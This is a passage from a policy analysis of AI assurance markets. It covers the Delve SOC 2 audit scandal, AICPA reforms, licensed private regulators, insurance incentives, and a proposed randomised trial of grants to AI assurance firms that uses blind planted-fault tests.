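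The company that described its price negotiations found that quite a few large customers never opened its SOC 2 report and simply recorded that it had one. Others asked detailed questions and wanted to see the penetration test, which did not exist, and the company lost several deals as a result. Customers who cared about security could therefore protect themselves, but only by doing some of the work the auditor was supposed to have done. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, also argues that buyers should look beyond the document to what is happening inside a supplier's systems.

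Even a diligent buyer would have struggled to discover the wider pattern, because SOC 2 reports are confidential and template text looks normal to someone who sees only one report. Hundreds of reports became available for comparison through a spreadsheet mistake, not through an investigation by a customer, investor or professional body. Several clients reacted within days of the files becoming public, so reputation did matter, but only after the accidental disclosure.

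### How common is it?

The figure of 493 out of 494 comes from a spreadsheet of audits mainly by one firm and covers at most about half of the customers Delve claimed, so it is not an estimate of how many SOC 2 reports are unreliable. Other customers used other auditors. DeepDelver describes Lovable's auditor, for example, as a serious firm, but also sees signs of Delve's templates in Lovable's report.

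The accounting profession regards the problem as wider than one company. In the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), an AICPA vice-president said that "some firms" relied too heavily on software vendors' platforms and did not apply enough professional judgement. The article does not name Delve or estimate how many firms did this.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Rubbinaccio, 2026) comes closest to providing data on the whole industry. Rubbinaccio, who works for a rival compliance vendor, collected 24,041 records of peer reviews, in which accountants check the work of other accounting firms, and identified 261 firms that do SOC 2 audits. But peer reviews grade firms, not individual reports, and a reviewer who opened only one SOC 2 file could not have noticed identical results in others. Good grades in the older records are therefore weak evidence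 that a firm's reports were sound. Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that new audit firms may not have a grade, because they can sell their services before their first review.

Researchers could get a much better estimate by asking a random sample of companies for their SOC 2 reports and comparing the auditors' test results. If none of 100 reports contained copied conclusions, the true share of reports that do would probably be below 3%. The researchers would also need to repeat some of the tests, because an auditor can invent results without copying them.

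### What accountants are changing

In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers that reviewing a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. When a firm looks risky, for example because it finishes audits implausibly fast, reviewers may now select several files, often about five, and compare them. If different clients have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures, the audits do not meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change how it manages quality or pay for an outside review of its completed work.

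Comparing five randomly chosen reports from a firm should catch firms that copy nearly everything. If half of a firm's reports share the same invented results, the chance that at least two of the five will be among them is about 81%. If only a fifth do, the chance falls to about 26%. A dishonest firm could also vary its wording, which language models make very easy. The back-checks in Gujarat were harder to evade because the checkers took new measurements instead of comparing paperwork.

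The AICPA has also proposed new criteria for SOC 2 reports. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the October draft would merge overlapping criteria, remove unnecessary ones and make reports easier to understand. It would also add points about AI, including how a company governs and monitors its models, manages training data and handles prompts meant to manipulate them. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the changes, they will apply to audits that start on or after 31 December 2027, though firms may adopt them earlier.

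SOC 2 reports could therefore become a common form of AI assurance, with accountants examining some of the same systems as specialist startups. Umesh's account does not link the proposals to Delve, and the proposals as described would not change who chooses or pays the auditor. A software vendor could quickly add the new AI controls to its template, so their value will depend on whether auditors test them at each client.

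## Other ways to spend the same money

The AICPA's proposed changes to SOC 2 would leave clients choosing and paying their auditors. A government with £10 million for AI assurance has more options. Besides funding startups, it can build tools for every assessor, hire its own evaluators, or help create customers who care about faults.

The table shows roughly what £10 million might buy if a careful audit costs £30,000 and a public evaluator costs £100,000 a year to employ.

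| Use | What £10 million might buy | What it mainly improves |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional grants | 40 grants of £250,000 | Detection |
| Grants tied to blind tests | 40 grants of £200,000 and £2 million of testing | Detection, and honest reporting if firms can't recognise the test |
| Shared tools | AI systems with known faults, open test software, and staff to maintain both | Detection |
| Public evaluators | 25 staff for four years | Both, if the evaluators have access and independence |
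| Support for demand | About 330 audits | Depends on who chooses the assessor and who suffers from a missed fault |

### Paying for promise or for results

Supporters of unconditional grants argue that a young firm needs money before it has results to show. The studies of startup grants support their case on growth, and the factory inspections suggest that training would improve detection. But the firm decides how to spend the grant, and it may hire salespeople and automate its paperwork instead of hiring testers. Its clients also keep the same influence over its reports.

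A government could instead pay half of each grant at the start and the rest once the firm passes a blind test, in which it evaluates systems without knowing which ones have planted faults or what those faults are. If the firm knows it is being tested, the result shows only whether it can find faults. To also measure whether it reports them honestly, the tester has to pose as an ordinary client.

The best evidence for paying by results comes from Gujarat, where auditors were paid for accuracy, though the researchers did not randomise that pay. Nobody appears to have tried paying AI assurance firms this way. Vendors might tune their products to the test. Waiting for results before receiving payment would also be hard on a startup with six months of cash, so these grants could favour firms that already have private investors.

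### Tools that every assessor can use

A public laboratory could build faulty AI systems for blind tests, keep some secret, and publish others for practice, along with free software for running tests. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends this kind of support and cites Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open test software, as an example. It also recommends that assessors develop tests on open models and then apply them to closed ones, to which developers often restrict access.

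A small improvement at many firms can be worth more than a large one at a few. Suppose each assurance firm checks ten systems with serious faults a year and reports 60% of the faults it finds. Grants that raised detection by 10 percentage points at 40 firms would add 24 reported faults a year. Shared tools that raised it by 5 points at all roughly 160 UK-based firms would add 48.

Open tools also let outsiders find mistakes, as they did with Giskard's scanner. That is good evidence for openness, but it doesn't show that assessors do better work with free tools. Developers can train their models on published tests, and the software will go out of date unless someone pays to maintain it.

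Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research into audit methods that are not yet available. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader can have in an audit. The lowest matches the best current practice and still relies heavily on what the developer tells the auditor. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Public money would be better spent on developing methods for them than on another compliance product, because a startup would struggle to raise private money for a method that may not work for years.

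### When a government should do the testing

A public evaluator does not need the developer's fees, so it has less reason to hide what it finds. When the UK set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, it argued that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems", as Hadfield and Clark (2023) recount in *Regulatory Markets*.

Stein and colleagues studied nine US auditing regimes in high-risk industries to see when public bodies do the work themselves. Public bodies were more involved where information was sensitive, companies' claims were expensive to verify, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies help design audits, collect evidence and judge it. In audits of radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

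Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical tests of advanced AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's internals. Under public oversight, private firms could do governance audits, security audits and tests that use only a model's outputs. This division is sensible, but the study describes how governments share out the work and does not measure whether the audits are effective.

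Public bodies can also do the job badly. Hadfield and Clark describe US oversight of aircraft safety before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as "grossly underfunded and inadequate". New York City's weak review of bias audits is another example.

Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. The 25 people in the table would achieve more in an existing institute than in a new one. They could run the few tests that private firms can't do, or recheck private firms' work. If each recheck took two people one month, they could do 150 a year, enough to make a careless assessor worry. But without a legal right of access, they would depend on developers' goodwill, just as private assessors do.

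### Licences for private regulators

Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, who works for the AI developer Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators. A government would set the required result, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and the regulators would invent ways to achieve it. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

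The licence is supposed to guarantee quality. A private regulator would have to show that its methods achieve the required result, and could lose its licence if they stopped doing so. To check a regulator of drones, for instance, officials might try to break into the drones' software, which resembles a seeded-fault test. Such checks would give the regulator a reason both to find faults and to report them honestly, because it could lose its licence for missing a fault or hiding one.

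Officials would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and rival regulators would have a reason to expose a cheat. But Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition may fail if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. Clients would choose mainly on cost and convenience, so a regulator that found 95% of faults might earn no more than one that just met a required 70%. The scheme also fails if officials don't enforce the licences. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were protected from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight.

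Several US states have taken up a milder version, in which the state approves "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems. California passed two such laws in September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes one of them, SB 813, as a voluntary framework that requires these organisations to have expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess.

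The other law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that these audits assess the "internal controls, processes or systems" a company needs to comply with state law, so a review of paperwork could apparently count. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

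Virginia has ordered a study of the idea, according to Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes it, and Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot. Illinois has gone further and now requires major developers of the most advanced AI to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Illinois law also gives the auditor access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026), which removes one of the main obstacles to detection.

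Two proposals in Congress would create a national system for verifying AI, though neither is law. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the federal government would license verifiers and large developers would hire them. The FRONTIER Act would create what Fathom calls a competitive marketplace of verifiers.

A mandate can bring assurance firms far more business than £10 million of grants. New York's experience suggests that the quality of the audits depends on what the law requires auditors to test and whether anyone checks their work. If developers choose their own verifiers, competition could reward leniency.

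*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests rewarding developers with a safe harbour, a form of legal protection, if they volunteer to follow a private body's rules. The body could take the protection away if they broke those rules, which would give it some power over its clients. But if the protection covered lawsuits, developers would also have less reason to want their faults found.

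Brundage and colleagues instead want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. They model it on the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. The board's inspections for 2025 found significantly fewer cases than in 2024 of auditors failing to gather enough evidence, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Auditors may have improved or inspectors may have become less strict, but AI assurance has no comparable record of auditors' failures.

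Some of the paper's many contributors belong to organisations that audit or insure AI systems. They would gain from more auditing, so their call for stricter checks on auditors is more persuasive than their call for more audits.

### Would an insurer look harder?

An insurer pays when something goes wrong, so it seems to have a better reason to find faults than a vendor whose client just wants a good report. In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that offers certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

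*AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes a certification that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for agents. The certification is still a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027. AIUC did not need a public grant to get started. Fortune (2025) reported that it raised $15 million from private investors.

Companies can already get certified to AIUC-1 on its own. Schellman, the firm that certified Workday, also audits against it. The standard changes every quarter to keep up with new research and incidents, according to Sensiba, another audit firm. One of KPMG's AI tools went through more than 900 technical tests, which found no critical or major vulnerabilities, CFO Dive reports. That is much more than a review of policies. But even if the tests had been a random sample of ordinary use, 900 passes would be consistent with a serious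 failure in one of every 300 uses. The number of tests also doesn't show how many faults they would have caught.

Insurance changes the incentives because an insurer that tests its own clients must pay for losses from faults it ignores, up to the policy limit. Suppose it finds a fault with a 5% chance of causing a claim within a year, and the client will pay a £20,000 premium for a policy that covers losses up to £1 million. If the insurer ignores the fault and the claim would reach that limit, it can expect to pay £50,000 and lose £30,000 overall, so it will insist on a repair. If the policy covers only £200,000, the expected payment is £10,000, so the insurer still expects to make money and has much less reason to object.

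Insurance does less to encourage detection. If one client in ten has such a fault, the average client costs the insurer £5,000 a year in claims under the £1 million policy. Even a perfect test is therefore worth only £5,000 a year per client, less than the £30,000 cost of a careful audit. The insurer can instead add £5,000 to every premium. It has a stronger reason to test an AI model that many of its clients share. If 200 clients used the same model, a test that prevented all those claims would be worth £1 million a year.

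An insurer also has little reason to look for faults that rarely lead to claims, such as hidden bias in hiring.

Whether AIUC has better incentives than an ordinary vendor depends on how much of each loss it bears. Some underwriting companies design policies and earn a commission while another insurer pays the claims. The accountant who signs the SOC 2 report in the joint certification would not normally pay those claims either. If the usual arrangement applies, the client will choose and pay the accountant.

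Different insurers may also share the cost of a single failure. Snape (2026), in *Does AI need its own insurance market?*, reports that dedicated AI policies are becoming more common, but much of the risk is still spread across policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes, directors' liability and traditional casualty losses. An insurer that pays for testing may therefore save a rival money.

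Governments can strengthen the incentive without subsidising anyone. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments rule on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks and require leading AI companies to have explicit cover before selling to the state. A high minimum for that cover would matter most, since the insurer in the example becomes careful only when its potential losses are large enough.

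### When the state is investor, customer and rule-maker

Public procurement could also give assurance firms demanding customers, but the UK government may buy from companies it partly owns. Sovereign AI advertises investment, computing time and government contracts together as "Tools only government can offer". Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* notes that the fund can also take a right of first refusal when a company next raises money, and that being a government supplier signals quality to other investors. Other parts of the government also help decide which audits companies need.

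Suppose the fund pays £2 million for a tenth of an assurance firm. If a new law requires yearly audits and the firm doubles in value, the public stake gains £2 million. If officials publish a test showing that the firm's product misses half of all serious faults, the stake could become worthless. These sums are tiny for the government, but they could matter a lot to officials whose reputation depends on the fund's success.

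The state can combine some roles well. The US Air Force's open competitions suggest that a funder who is also a customer can attract useful technology. The worst conflict arises when the state owns a firm and also makes rules for its market or judges its work.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that different people hold these roles. Sovereign AI's professional investment team invests on commercial terms, while UKAS accredits assessors. This separation should stop an investment manager from lowering the standard for a portfolio company, but it offers less protection if the officials on both sides answer to the same minister.

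Separation can also keep useful information from the people who need it. A department that finds a tool misses dangerous AI agents should tell the fund, the regulators and other buyers, most simply by publishing its test results. The government could also forbid companies to present a public investment as proof that their products work. It could sell its shares in firms that provide a type of audit before making that audit compulsory.

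### A £10 million trial

For £10 million, a government could test whether grants make assessors more rigorous. It would invite assurance firms to apply and divide 66 of them by lottery into three groups of 22:

- Firms with unconditional grants get £150,000 each, somewhat more than the US energy awards that worked.
- Firms with conditional grants get £75,000 at the start and another £75,000 if they pass a blind test.
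- Firms in the comparison group get £10,000 for taking part and no grant.

Every firm would do two small jobs before the grants and two more 18 months later. In each job it would check 40 small AI models, such as tools that screen job applications. Half would have a planted fault, and the other half would have none, to measure how often the firm raised false alarms. In each pair, one job would come openly from a public body that wanted to hear about every fault. The other would come from what looked like an ordinary company, which would hint that it hoped for a clean report and had more work to offer.

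Comparing the two jobs would help separate detection from honest reporting. Suppose a firm reports 15 of the 20 faults to the public body but only nine of 20 to the company. Its detection is about 0.75 and its rigor 0.45, which implies honest reporting of 0.6 (0.45 divided by 0.75) if the firm looked equally hard both times. If it took less care for the company, poorer detection explains part of the gap.

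| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 44 grants of £150,000 (if every firm with a conditional grant passes) | £6.6 million |
| Payments to 22 comparison firms | £0.22 million |
| 264 test jobs at £7,500 each | £1.98 million |
| Faulty models, staff and analysis | £1.2 million |
| Total | £10 million |

Testing the firms before the grants reduces the number of firms needed, because researchers can adjust for each firm's initial score. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the correlation between a firm's earlier and later scores is 0.5. With 21 firms in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two groups. It would probably miss a five-point difference.

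If unconditional grants raised scores only on the public body's jobs, they would have made firms better at detecting problems, but clients would still have influenced what firms reported. The government should then spend its next £10 million on changing who chooses and pays assessors. If only the conditional grants raised scores, future grants should include a blind test. If neither funded group scored higher than the comparison firms but the funded firms' sales grew faster, the subsidy would have helped firms grow without making their evaluations more rigorous.

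Recruitment would be the hardest part. Many UK-based assurance firms don't test models, so the organisers might have to admit foreign firms. Firms that expected to do badly might not apply. Applicants would also have to agree in advance that a future client might be a tester. Knowing this could make firms in all three groups more honest for a while, which would hide some of the effect of the grants.

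The final jobs should include kinds of fault that were absent from the first ones, to show whether the firms had become better at finding faults in general. A body that owns no shares in the firms should run the tests and commit at the start to publishing the results.
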